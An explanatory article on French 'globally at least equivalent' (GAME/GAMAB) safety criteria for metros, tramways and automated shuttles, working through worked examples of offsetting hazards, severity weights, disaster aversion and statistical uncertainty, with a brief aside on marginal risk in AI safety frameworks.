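# Offsetting one hazard's increase against others' decreases under global-equivalence safety criteria

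## What "globally at least equivalent" means

A global-equivalence criterion accepts a new system if its total risk is no higher than an existing system's. France applies such a rule, called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent"), to metros, tramways and automated shuttles. Railway engineers also call it GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). The word "globally" causes most of the difficulty, because a new system is seldom better than the old one in every respect.

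Suppose that a transport operator replaces shuttles with human drivers by automated ones. The automated shuttles have half as many ordinary collisions. Every so often, however, their software takes an overturned lorry for open road and drives into it without braking, a mistake that no driver in the old fleet ever made. Some invented figures, for a billion kilometres of service:

| Hazard | Old shuttles: deaths | Old shuttles: serious injuries | New shuttles: deaths | New shuttles: serious injuries |
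|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary collisions | 8 | 60 | 4 | 30 |
| Driving into an overturned lorry | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Both together | 8 | 60 | 6 | 40 |

With the new shuttles, fewer people die and fewer suffer serious injuries, but two people die in a kind of crash that did not exist before. Whether the shuttles are "at least as safe" depends on what exactly has to be at least equal, and stating that precisely requires a few terms.

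CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, defines a *hazard* in its report *Systematic allocation of safety integrity requirements* (2001) as an object, condition or state that could lead to an accident. People who compare whole systems also use the word for a kind of accident, such as a derailment or a pedestrian strike, and debates about offsetting mostly concern hazards in this looser sense. *Risk* combines how often a loss is likely to occur with how severe it is likely to be. This definition comes from the railway standard EN 50126-1 and also appears in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the main French guide to the criterion, published by STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

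The standard's definition has only "combination" in it. To get a *total risk*, an analyst has to go further, multiply frequency by severity for each hazard and add up the products:

R = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of accidents from hazard i, and sᵢ is the average harm per accident. All harm must be in the same unit, so a number called a *severity weight* converts one kind of harm into another. If ten serious injuries count as much as one death, the old shuttles have a total of 8 + 6 = 14 and the new ones 6 + 4 = 10. Choosing the weight is a judgement about what matters, and when deaths and injuries move in opposite directions, that choice alone can determine which total is lower.

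The *baseline* is what the new system has to match. In the example it is the old shuttles, and in other cases a comparable tram line or the average human driver. An *offset* is an increase in one hazard that a regulator or developer accepts because other hazards decrease. In the example, overturned-lorry crashes add 3 to the total (two deaths, plus ten injuries each counted as a tenth of a death), and the reduction in harm from ordinary collisions lowers it by 7.

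A *safety case* is the document in which a developer argues all this. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it, in a passage that *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces, as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. CENELEC defines it more narrowly, as a documented demonstration that the product complies with its specified safety requirements. The difference matters for offsetting because a product can comply with every specified requirement without anyone having argued that its total risk is lower than the baseline's.

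### The French rule

Article 3 of the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) sets a safety requirement for guided public transport. Anyone who builds a new system, or modifies part of an existing one, must achieve a "niveau global de sécurité" (overall level of safety) for users, operating staff and third parties that is at least equivalent to one of two reference levels. The first is the existing level of safety, taking into account developments in the *règles de l'art*, the accepted technical rules of the trade. The second is the level of safety of systems or subsystems with comparable services or functions, taking into account experience in operating them. Under article 4, the applicant appoints a qualified body to assess whether the system can meet this objective throughout its life.

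Article 3 sets one overall safety level for three groups of people and does not require equivalence for each hazard or each group, so read literally it permits an offset. The wording also leaves open whose harm is counted in practice. The article names operating staff, but STRMTG's guide covers drivers and leaves out the workplace health and safety of operating and maintenance staff. A project team that follows the guide therefore counts a narrower range of harm than the decree might suggest.

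The baseline also changes over time. A developer who copies a tramway from twenty years ago matches the old level of safety, but article 3 also requires the developer to take account of what the trade has learned since. In *Risk acceptance criteria*, lecture slides that accompany their textbook, the Norwegian risk researchers Haugen and Rausand interpret "at least" as requiring continuous improvement from one system to the next. The words alone do not require this, since an exact copy is at least as good as its original, and STRMTG accordingly explains equivalence as non-regression. In the French rule, the pressure to improve comes from the clause on the rules of the trade.

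Both names come from French transport practice. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), GAME existed in France before the European Union's common safety method for assessing railway risk, which includes the same idea under the name "comparison with a similar reference system". GAMAB had a heading in CENELEC's 2001 report, and STRMTG completed the first version of its GAME guide in November 2006. Haugen and Rausand note that the Norwegian railway infrastructure owner applied a similar principle when it changed its system.

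The railway standard EN 50126 lays down how engineers specify and demonstrate reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Its current first part, *EN 50126-1* (2024), sets no targets for specific railway applications, so the decision about how much risk is tolerable has to come from elsewhere, and GAMAB is one possible source. The CENELEC report, whose purpose was to show how engineers get from a tolerable risk to concrete requirements for signalling equipment, places GAMAB beside other ways of finding a tolerable rate for each hazard. With methods of this kind, engineers derive the rates from the performance of existing systems, by statistics or by analysis, without calculating the resulting risk. The comparison therefore produces one tolerable rate per hazard and does not require a single total.

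French and European usage also differ on whether the principle is an objective or a method. In an article in Global Railway Review, GAMAB is one method of showing that a risk is acceptable, by comparison with an equivalent reference system, and explicit risk estimation is the fallback where neither this nor the other standard method works. In France, GAME is the objective, and STRMTG accepts three ways to meet it: conformity with the rules of the trade, comparison with an existing system, and explicit risk analysis. A French project can thus satisfy GAME without being compared with any particular predecessor.

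The principle has since spread to road transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) sets out how to demonstrate it for automated passenger transport under article R. 3152-2 of the French transport code, so the shuttle example is less hypothetical than it may seem. A supplement, STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* (automated road transport systems), covers innovative systems whose developers must demonstrate equivalence without a standard for the complete system or an acceptable reference system.

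### Three readings of "globally"

Authors who explain GAME and GAMAB agree on the formula and disagree, mostly without noticing it, on what its first word means.

STRMTG takes "globally" to define the scope of the examination. The developer must identify the risks that arise from operating the system as a whole, set safety requirements for each subsystem and interface, and track those requirements throughout development. Separate proofs for the subsystems do not amount to a proof for the whole system, because every network is unique and good doors on a good train do not guarantee safe boarding at a given platform. "At least equivalent" applies to the measures. The developer must show, without any arithmetic, that each measure is sufficient, preferably because it conforms to a recognised standard, or else because comparable systems already use it with good results.

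Haugen and Rausand take "globally" to mean that only the total risk counts. In their account, GAMAB "does not consider particular risks", and the distribution of risks may differ between systems. Under this reading, any hazard may grow, and new ones may appear, as long as decreases elsewhere keep the total from rising.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* states nearly the opposite, that a new system is acceptable under GAME if its deviations from the existing system "do not introduce new risks or increase existing risks". Read hazard by hazard, as the plural "risks" suggests, this is a per-hazard criterion, which requires every hazard to be no worse than in the baseline.

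Whether the automated shuttles pass depends on the reading. If only the sum counts, they pass, with a total of 10 against 14. If each hazard has to be matched, they fail, because the overturned-lorry crash is new and its old value was zero. If "globally" means that the developer must examine the whole system, the figures alone can't decide the result. However good the total is, the developer must have found the failure in advance, written a requirement for obstacle recognition and shown that the measures against the failure are sufficient.

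The same acronym may have come to carry both the sum and the hazard-by-hazard meaning because meeting the second guarantees the first. If no hazard's risk has grown and no new hazard has appeared, the total cannot have grown either. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is often easier to prove, since it avoids the need for severity weights and most of the frequencies. The method that STRMTG calls *approche par écarts* (approach by deviations) works along these lines. The developer lists every difference between the new system and its reference, evaluates each one and treats those that need it. Someone who has only seen the criterion applied this way could well mistake this method of proof for the criterion itself.

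The hazard-by-hazard reading is the weakest interpretation of the decree, because the word "global" in article 3 would be redundant if every hazard had to be matched. But the pure sum does not describe French practice either. STRMTG considers an exclusively quantitative demonstration out of place for a whole system, given the number and complexity of the factors. It grants that the principle brings "une certaine souplesse" (a certain flexibility), but it rules out some trades between kinds of accident altogether. Its guide is not regulation, but compliance with it creates a presumption of conformity with the decree, which gives project teams a strong reason to adopt STRMTG's reading over a literal one.

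### Related criteria

Two other well-known criteria do not depend on a predecessor. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British principle under which a risk must be reduced until the cost of further measures is "grossly disproportionate" to their benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the usual test. MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality", is a German cap on the risk that a new system may add to a person's life. Haugen and Rausand put it at 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, one twentieth of the rate at which 5- to 15-year-olds, the age group least at risk, die from technical causes such as machines, transport and sport.

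A system can meet global equivalence but fail ALARP, or the reverse. A system that is safer than its predecessor still fails ALARP if a cheap improvement has not been made. Conversely, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* warns of a "serious potential safety gap" in ALARP when a new technology has no practicable way to reduce its risk to an acceptable level. Comparison with the existing system would expose such a case. Koopman (2018), in *Different types of risk analysis*, lists a further German rule, *mindestens gleiche Sicherheit* or "at least the same level of safety", which is comparative like GAMAB but applies mainly to single departures from accepted practice.

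Self-driving cars are now compared with human drivers. A *positive risk balance* is the requirement that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) describes it as superior performance in a statistical comparison with human drivers, and connects it with ISO 5083, an international standard then in preparation, and with a German ethics commission's June 2017 recommendations. Strictly read, the requirement is stricter than GAME, since equal harm would satisfy "at least equivalent" but would not be a positive balance.

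In debates about artificial intelligence, the corresponding term is *marginal risk*, the risk that an AI model adds to a stated baseline. Some AI companies refer to marginal risk in their safety frameworks. The baseline may be what a malicious person could already do with a search engine, or with models that other developers have released. The result depends on the choice of baseline, much as it depends in France on the choice of reference system.

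Summing risks can also fail for advanced AI in a way it does not for trams. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. No decrease in other hazards could then offset that risk, and if the baseline also contained an infinite term, the two totals could not be ranked. The paper proposes using ALARP, under which a developer considers what more it could reasonably do about the risk and does not need to calculate a total.

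## How a total lets one hazard grow while others shrink

Rail companies trade one hazard against another in everyday operation. Slowing trains in extreme weather makes a derailment less likely but causes delays. RSSB's *Risk Management*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, describes how these delays lead to crowded stations, frustrated passengers and more assaults on staff. Readers can pick a weather condition and a speed restriction for a hypothetical 100 mph line and see the net change in safety risk. A restriction improves safety only if it reduces the derailment risk by more than it increases all the other risks combined.

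The same comparison works for any system. If fᵢ and sᵢ again stand for the frequency and severity of hazard i in the baseline, and fᵢ′ and sᵢ′ for those in the new system, the change in the risk from hazard i is

Δᵢ = fᵢ′sᵢ′ − fᵢsᵢ

A global-equivalence criterion requires that the changes sum to zero or less:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ ≤ 0

A per-hazard criterion requires that no hazard increases, so Δᵢ ≤ 0 for every i. Any new hazard, however rare, breaks this condition, as the overturned-lorry crashes did.

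In an invented example, a baseline transport system causes 200 serious injuries and 10 pedestrian deaths per 100 million km and has no mass accidents. A new system causes 120 serious injuries and 8 pedestrian deaths over the same distance, but on average it has one accident that kills 20 people every 500 million km, or 0.2 per 100 million km. A serious injury counts as a tenth of a death.

| Hazard | Baseline | New system | Change, in deaths |
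|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 200 | 120 | −8 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Mass accidents (20 deaths each) | 0 | 0.2 | +4 |
| Total, in deaths | 30 | 24 | −6 |

The new system passes, with a total of 24 against 30, because the fall in injuries more than offsets the increase in deaths from 10 to 12.

How an analyst divides up the hazards does not affect the total, but it can affect whether a system meets a per-hazard criterion. If the analyst combined all three rows under one heading, "collisions", the table would show a single decrease of 6. The new system would then meet a per-hazard criterion too, because the two criteria are the same when there is only one hazard on the list.

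The unit of exposure also matters. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car whose technical failures kill someone with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per year. A thousand such cars cause 0.01 deaths a year and 10 million cause 100, although nothing changes for the individual owner. In the invented system, if the new service attracts over 25% more travel than the old one, it causes more harm per year even though it causes less per kilometre.

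Anyone who claims an offset should publish each hazard's frequency and severity in both systems, and the distance or time the figures refer to, because the total alone doesn't show whether any hazard grew. The total also doesn't show who is harmed. The British rail regulator (ORR), in *Common safety indicators*, assesses risk separately for passengers, employees, level crossing users, trespassers and others, and also gives a figure for society as a whole.

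### What an injury counts for

Let w be the severity weight of a serious injury, in deaths. The baseline total is then 10 + 200w and the new total is 12 + 120w. At w = 0.1 the totals are 30 and 24, so the new system passes. At w = 0.01 they are 12 and 13.2, so it fails. The totals are equal when 80w = 2, or w = 0.025. The new system causes two more deaths and 80 fewer serious injuries, so it passes if 40 serious injuries are at least as bad as one death.

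For its railway safety targets, the European Commission (2009) treats one serious injury as statistically equivalent to 0.1 deaths. The British rail industry adds up "fatalities and weighted injuries", and RSSB's glossary, *GB mainline railway*, gives two versions of the weights. In the older version, one death equals 10 major injuries, 200 of the more serious minor injuries or 1,000 of the less serious ones. In the newer version, one death equals 8 "specified" injuries, a category for people at work that includes most bone fractures, or 40 "severe hospital" injuries, the category for passengers and others taken from the scene to a hospital.

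The industry switched on 21 January 2021. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the main reason was to align the injury categories with current accident-reporting regulations. The switch also changed how much some injuries count. Before it, a passenger who left the scene by ambulance and spent two days in hospital counted as a tenth of a death, while one who left by ambulance but went home the same evening counted as a two-hundredth. Both now count as a fortieth, because the new category averages over serious and minor cases.

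One fortieth is 0.025, the value at which the result of the invented example reverses. If its injuries were "severe hospital" injuries, both totals would be 15. The new system would then pass under "at least equivalent" but fail under a positive risk balance, which requires a lower total. If the same people counted as major injuries under the older weights, the new system would pass comfortably, even though the vehicles were the same.

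A claimant should therefore state the weight, its source and the injuries it covers. The claimant should also give the unweighted counts beside the total, so that readers who use another weight can redo the sum. The break-even weight is probably the most useful single figure, because readers can compare it with the weights in use. If the case holds for any weight above 0.025, for example, the weight used in European rail practice is four times the break-even value, and the newer British weight for passengers leaves no margin.

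### Extra weight for disasters

So far, twenty deaths in one accident have counted the same as twenty deaths in twenty accidents. Many people who work on safety think the single accident is worse, and some regulators have built that view into their criteria. In the invented system, with injuries weighted at 0.1, the mass accidents contribute 4 deaths to a total of 24. If each of those deaths counted m times as much as an ordinary one, the new total would be 20 + 4m, which exceeds the baseline's 30 when m is above 2.5.

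Analysts often write the extra weight as a power, so that an accident with N deaths has severity N^α. Here α = 1 means plain counting and α above 1 means disaster aversion. The new system passes as long as 0.2 × 20^α ≤ 10, which gives α ≤ ln 50 / ln 20, or about 1.31. At that value, 20 deaths in one accident count as much as about 50 separate deaths.

Authorities that decide how close people may live to a chemical plant have used such weights for decades. They plot an FN curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, and compare it with a limit line of the form C/N^α. TU Delft's chapter calls the line risk neutral for α = 1 and risk averse for α = 2. The Dutch line for industrial sites has C = 10⁻³ and α = 2, so accidents with 10 or more deaths should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.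 *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), describes the line as an orienting value, and it was never a hard legal limit. The Environment Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, no longer prescribes the calculated curve. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that the act does oblige authorities to take into account the chance that ten or more people die.

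Flanders has a harsher rule for large chemical sites. Its limit line stops at a maximum number of casualties, and any accident above that maximum breaches the criterion, whatever its probability. Critics find it illogical to attach a fixed cap to a probabilistic test. Schaerlaekens (2025), who works for the Flemish government, defends the cap in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied*. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who ranks avoiding catastrophes above minimising expected deaths. Schaerlaekens regards a realistic accident with over 1,000 casualties as an avoidable catastrophe, and thinks the debate should then be about which scenarios are too unrealistic to count.

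The British record on disaster aversion is mixed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed a single point as the limit of tolerability: an accident with 50 or more deaths should not happen more than once in 5,000 years. When HSE estimated the risk around some 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 exceeded this limit. Carter, Hirst and colleagues (2001), in *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning*, describe a "risk integral" that HSE specialists used for new sites. The integral is F times N, integrated over the curve, and they write that it includes "a substantial allowance for numerical risk aversion". Summed over whole numbers of deaths, one accident with 20 deaths contributes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 times its frequency, against 20 times under plain counting. Opinion had shifted by 2009, when O'Donnell's *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* reported on a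 review for HSE. The balance of opinion in that review favoured keeping disaster aversion out of the numerical estimate, though there was some support for considering it in the wider decision.

British rail companies give no extra weight to multi-death accidents or dreaded deaths, such as death by fire. In *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, Anson Jack, who was director of policy, research and risk at RSSB, cites research in which people valued preventing a multi-death accident no more highly than preventing the same number of single deaths. Nor did they place a higher value on preventing dreaded deaths. The companies therefore use one value per prevented death, about £1.6 million at the time. Government may go further. In 1999 it made a form of train protection compulsory, although a later cost-benefit analysis did not show that the measure was needed to reduce risk as far as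 reasonably practicable.

These weights give very different totals for the invented system. The baseline stays at 30 in every row because each of its fatal accidents kills only one person. The exponent 0.84 comes from Rheinberger's survey on road accidents, discussed below.

| Severity of an accident with N deaths | Mass accidents contribute | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.84 (road accident survey) | 2.5 | 22.5 | passes |
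| N (British rail companies) | 4 | 24 | passes |
| N^1.31 (break-even) | 10 | 30 | equal |
| 1 + 2 + … + N (risk integral) | 42 | 62 | fails |
| N² (slope of the Dutch line) | 80 | 100 | fails |

The last row represents the Dutch rule only loosely, because a limit line is not a sum. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) explain in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that comparing a curve with such a line amounts to a minimax rule, in which only the worst point of the curve decides. A site that breaches the line at 100 deaths can't make up for it by having fewer accidents with one death. Such limit lines therefore prevent offsets between accident sizes even when α = 1, whereas a plain sum would allow them.

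Another way to penalise disasters is to add a multiple of the spread. TU Delft's chapter describes a Dutch proposal to limit E + kσ, where E is the expected number of deaths per year, σ the standard deviation and k = 3. Its example compares one death with probability 0.01 a year and 100 deaths with probability 0.0001 a year. Both average 0.01 deaths, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. (The textbook prints nearly equal values, because its formula has N where an all-or-nothing accident requires N².)

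Under this index, whether an offset passes can depend on the distance over which harm is counted. Suppose that accidents in the invented system occur independently at constant rates, with injuries at 0.1. Over 100 million km, the index is about 40 for the baseline and 52 for the new system, so the new system fails. Over a billion km, the figures are about 333 and 330, so it passes. Expected harm grows in proportion to distance, but the spread grows only with its square root. A larger fleet or a longer accounting period can therefore shrink the penalty for disasters relative to expected harm.

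Supporters of giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents often argue that the public wants it, but surveys mostly contradict this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, wrote in 1975 that the public appears to accept many small accidents more readily than rarer, more severe ones with a smaller total impact. But Rheinberger and Treich reviewed experiments in which people choose between risks to others' lives, and found more evidence against disaster aversion than for it. In a study of the London Underground, 222 people judged whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of these, 20% agreed and 67% thought the separate accidents worse. Asked where a safety budget should go, 23% chose large accidents. Rheinberger's own survey on road accidents produced an estimated α of 0.84, meaning that respondents gave each death in a large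 accident slightly less weight than a death on its own.

These results have limits. The choices were hypothetical, few respondents ever have to decide for a whole society, and most scenarios put fewer than 1,000 people at risk. Framing also changed some answers drastically. A study of nuclear power and another of 22 high-ranking French administrators did find disaster aversion. Dread of a technology may matter more than the number of deaths, which would fit the literature O'Donnell summarises, where society reacts strongly to accidents that signal future danger or for which it can blame a company or government. These concerns are real, but a power of N is a poor measure of them.

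A better argument for extra weight is that the death count omits some harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he argues that losing two thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. This argument is convincing for national collapse, but it hardly applies to a bus accident with 20 deaths, after which hospitals, courts and families go on functioning.

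The argument against giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people is that it leads to more deaths overall. With α = 1.31, a regulator would accept up to 50 separate deaths to avoid one accident with 20. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to prefer a shared fate in some cases. If a family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft has an unknown defect, each member's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or apart, but flying together nearly removes the chance that some survive to mourn the others.

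O'Donnell warns that when the exponent α is above 1, developers can get inconsistent decisions by "salami slicing", or submitting a project in pieces. At α = 2, an accident that could kill 100 people in a new estate has a severity of 10,000. If the developer splits the estate into ten applications for 10 people each, the severities add up to only 1,000. He also notes that estimates are less accurate for accidents with many deaths, which are the ones the exponent magnifies.

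For accidents of the size that trains and road vehicles cause, the evidence favours counting each death equally as the starting point. A claimant who uses another weight should say why. Either way, the claimant should report how many deaths a mass accident is expected to cause and the exponent at which the offset fails. An authority that wants to give disasters extra weight can then apply its own exponent. French guidance instead rules out certain offsets whatever the weights.

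### Many events on one side, few or none on the other

The figure of 0.2 mass accidents, treated as a fact so far, would in practice be the least certain number in the table. The increase involves an event that may never have happened, while the decrease involves events that happen often.

After its first 100 million km, the new system has recorded about 120 serious injuries, compared with the baseline's 200. Chance alone would move that count by about 11 either way, so the drop is beyond doubt. The evidence on pedestrian deaths is weaker, since 8 deaths, give or take 3, could easily come from a system no better than the baseline, which has 10. The new system has most likely had no mass accidents. The chance of having none is 82% if the true rate is 0.2 per 100 million km, and still 61% if the rate is 0.5, where the system's total only just equals the baseline's. Having no mass accidents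 therefore barely helps distinguish between the two rates.

If accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in D kilometres is e^(−λD), which falls to 5% when λD is about 3. Any rate above about 3/D would therefore have produced at least one accident with a probability of over 95%. If no accidents have occurred, 3/D is the 95% upper limit for the true rate.

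After 100 million km without a mass accident, the upper limit is 3 mass accidents per 100 million km, or 60 deaths, so the new system's total could be anywhere from 20 to 80 deaths. To bring the upper limit down to the break-even rate of 0.5, where the total only equals the baseline, the operator needs 3/0.5 = 6 times that distance, or 600 million km without a mass accident. This calculation doesn't allow for uncertainty in the other figures.

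A safe system can also easily fail to prove its safety through bad luck. If the true rate is 0.2, the chance of driving 600 million km without a mass accident is only about 30%. One mass accident raises the upper limit to about 4.7/D and the required distance to about 950 million km.

The weights chosen earlier also affect the distance the operator needs. With an injury weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the break-even rate drops to 0.3, and the operator needs a billion km. With α = 2 for disasters, the rate drops to 0.025, and the operator needs 12 billion km. Giving more weight to mass accidents therefore makes it harder to show from operating experience alone whether the criterion is met.

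Severity is uncertain too. Jack compares two similar British train accidents, one at Southall that killed 7 people and one at Ladbroke Grove that killed 31. At the invented system's rate of 0.2, the total would exceed the baseline's only if mass accidents killed more than 50 people on average. An analyst who knew only about Southall would have little idea how close a typical accident might come to that figure.

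The same problem arises in official statistics. The Department for Infrastructure's *Common Safety Indicators Report*, which covers Northern Ireland's railways, describes the test against national rail safety targets. If both the latest year and a five-year moving average exceed the reference value, the assessor allows a tolerance of 20%. If the average exceeds the reference value by more than that tolerance, the assessor identifies the single worst accident of the five years. On a small network, one accident can dominate five years of data, so a worse average does not necessarily mean that the railway has become less safe.

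Engineers can reduce the test distance by splitting the rare event into parts. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) use recorded driving to estimate how often a vehicle meets a given traffic scenario. They then simulate the scenario to find the probability of a crash and its consequences, multiply the three numbers and integrate over all scenarios. Suppose the invented mass accident happens when a vehicle fails to brake for a stopped coach, and recorded traffic contains 40 such encounters per 100 million km. The vehicle then reaches the break-even rate of 0.5 accidents per 100 million km if it fails in 1.25% of encounters. To rule out a failure rate that high, an engineer needs 3/0.0125 = 240 tests without a failure, instead of 600 million km of driving.

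This approach requires far less testing, but it depends on assumptions that the road test did not need. The 240 tests have to resemble real encounters in light, weather, speed and the position of the coach, and the simulator has to reproduce what the sensors would see. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore ask manufacturers to document how they validated their scenario databases, simulation tools and models. Measured crash rates from automated vehicles on public roads can provide a check on some of these estimates, mainly for the frequent kinds of crash.

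For each row of the table, a claimant has to disclose how many events the estimate is based on and the distance over which they were counted. If a hazard had no events, the table should show the upper limit next to the best estimate. If the estimate comes from a model, the reader also needs the model's assumptions and the evidence for them.

### Missing hazards and failures that strike a whole fleet

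An upper limit of 3/D can be applied only to a hazard that somebody has identified. An unlisted hazard adds nothing to the total, and this error favours the new system. The baseline's total comes from accident records, which include every death whether or not an engineer foresaw its cause. The new system's total comes partly from a list of predicted hazards, so it leaves out deaths from any hazard missing from that list.

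van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, a paper for railway operators, is blunt about risk estimates for wholly new systems. Analysts overlook things that later turn out to be extremely relevant, most of the data are educated guesses, and "a man can only identify risks that he can imagine". He also doubts that testing would reveal a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. Op den Camp and de Gelder face the same difficulty on the road, where the number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite. They propose linking scenario databases from different countries, with metrics for how well a selection covers the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. This helps with situations that somebody has recorded somewhere. It does less for failures that arise from the new technology itself, since no conventional vehicle has ever produced them.

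Carter and colleagues conclude that when options differ in nature, such as moving dangerous goods by road, rail or pipeline, uncertainty can make the numerical results unsuitable for a decision. This applies to offsets when human drivers are compared with automated ones, because they also differ in nature. When two versions of the same tram are compared, however, unlisted hazards probably affect both totals alike and largely cancel out.

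One remedy is to leave a margin in the total for unlisted hazards. In the invented system, with injuries at 0.1 and the mass accident rate at its best estimate, unlisted hazards could add 6 deaths per 100 million km before the new total reached the baseline's. The claimant can state this margin and argue that it is enough, for instance by citing how much unforeseen harm earlier new systems caused. Carter and colleagues also require an analyst to state clearly any relevant factor that the analysis excludes. Schaerlaekens also asks for a list of scenarios rejected as too unlikely, which lets an outsider look for gaps.

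Failures that strike a whole fleet together are a further difficulty. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently, but a thousand vehicles with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, for example after a faulty update. Rheinberger and Treich compare the sum of N independent risks with N times a single risk. Both have the same expected number of deaths, but the second has a more catastrophic distribution because either everyone lives or everyone dies.

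Suppose the new fleet drives a billion km a year, and once in 50 years a bad update kills 500 people in separate crashes within an hour. That adds an average of 10 deaths a year, or one per 100 million km. The new total rises from 24 to 25, and the system still passes. There is an 82% chance that the hazard would not show up in ten years of operation, or 10 billion km of driving.

The 3/D rule gives too low an upper limit because it assumes that kilometres are independent, which does not hold here. A month of driving by 10,000 identical vehicles is a single trial of whatever affects all of them at once. If updates cause the failure, each update counts as one trial, and 60 updates without a failure lower the upper limit only to about 5% per update. After each update, it is also uncertain how far the previous version's record still applies. Claimants should therefore report how much of their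 distance the current software has driven, how many updates the record covers, and which components or services all vehicles share.

If a regulator gives disasters extra weight, the claimant must also say what counts as one accident. Rheinberger and Treich define a catastrophe as a bunching of deaths and leave open whether the deaths share a cause, a time or a place. At α = 2, the bad update contributes 1 to the total if analysts count it as 500 accidents with one death each, and 500 if they count it as one accident.

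## What French transport guidance lets a project offset

In its 2022 guide to GAME, which covers metros, tramways and secondary railways, STRMTG permits some offsets, refuses others, and asks for a proof that deals with accidents mostly one kind at a time. It doesn't prescribe a severity weight or an exponent for disasters, so a French team building a tramway doesn't have to choose either.

### Two offsets that STRMTG refuses

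STRMTG separates collective risks (accidents that can hurt many people at once, such as derailments, collisions and fires) from individual risks (accidents that hurt one person, such as a train striking a pedestrian or dragging someone along). A team may not use gains on individual risks to make up for shortfalls on collective risks. STRMTG treats collective accidents separately because of their severity and their potential impact in the media, which it describes as a "phénomène d'aversion" (aversion effect).

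This ban would stop the invented system with the mass accidents if that system were a tramway. Suppose that all its serious injuries and pedestrian deaths came from accidents that hurt one person. Per 100 million km, and with ten serious injuries counted as one death, individual risk fell by 10 deaths, collective risk rose by 4, and the total fell by 6. If ΔC is the change in collective risk and ΔI the change in individual risk, a plain global-equivalence criterion requires

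ΔC + ΔI ≤ 0

and the ban in effect adds a condition:

ΔC ≤ 0

The invented system meets the first inequality but fails the second. No severity weight would make it pass, because avoided injuries can no longer offset mass accidents. Test driving wouldn't be enough either, because the baseline had no mass accidents, and no distance driven without one could prove that the new rate is equally low. The team would have to show that its measures against mass accidents are sufficient.

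The ban applies only to increases in collective risk offset by decreases in individual risk, not to the reverse. For example, standing passengers may fall when a tram brakes hard to avoid hitting another tram. The ban doesn't affect a design that brakes harder, causing more falls (an individual risk) but fewer collisions (a collective risk). STRMTG does forbid exchanges such as braking more gently to protect standing passengers when this leads to more collisions. The ban also doesn't cover exchanges within one class, such as accepting more fires in return for fewer derailments.

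In the invented system, refusing the offset forgoes a net reduction of 6 deaths or their equivalent per 100 million km. If only deaths count, however, the refusal saves two lives, because deaths would have risen from 10 to 12. Neither of STRMTG's reasons settles whether the ban prevents more harm than it causes. A total already counts severity, and Rheinberger and Treich found little evidence that people prefer separate deaths to the same number in one accident. A better argument, which STRMTG does not make, is that the rate of a rare accident is usually the least certain number in the comparison, so without the ban a well-measured gain could hide a badly measured loss.

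STRMTG also does not let a team count the safety gained when travellers switch from road to a new line. Suppose a tramway carries 100 million passenger-kilometres a year, and 40 million of them replace car journeys that would have killed 4 people per billion passenger-kilometres. The shift prevents 0.16 deaths a year. If the team could count this, its tramway could cause about one more death every six years than a comparable line and still pass. This allowance would be largest in towns with the most dangerous roads.

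STRMTG excludes the shift because counting it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Its rules on baselines would help spread the lower standard, since a line with a good record over two years of operation can become the reference for the next project. The drawback is that if the required safety measures make a tramway so expensive that the town abandons it, the 40 million passenger-kilometres stay on the road, with the deaths that road travel causes. A town council can still weigh those deaths when it decides whether to build, because STRMTG excludes them only from the proof that the tramway itself is safe.

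### Weaknesses that a team may make up for

STRMTG is more lenient about offsetting between the parts of a system. If a project has a structural weakness, the team "peut (et doit)" (may, and must) compensate for it with a gain in another structural feature, or make it acceptable through an operating measure such as a special maintenance rule. The team has to justify the exchange in both cases.

Suppose a narrow street forces a tramway into a tight curve, and derailments caused by the track rise from 2 to 3 per billion km. The team chooses better wheels and inspects them more often, which cuts derailments caused by wheel defects from 3 to 1.5. Total derailments fall from 5 to 4.5. Although one cause of derailment has grown, the derailment hazard has not, so the project would also meet a per-hazard criterion.

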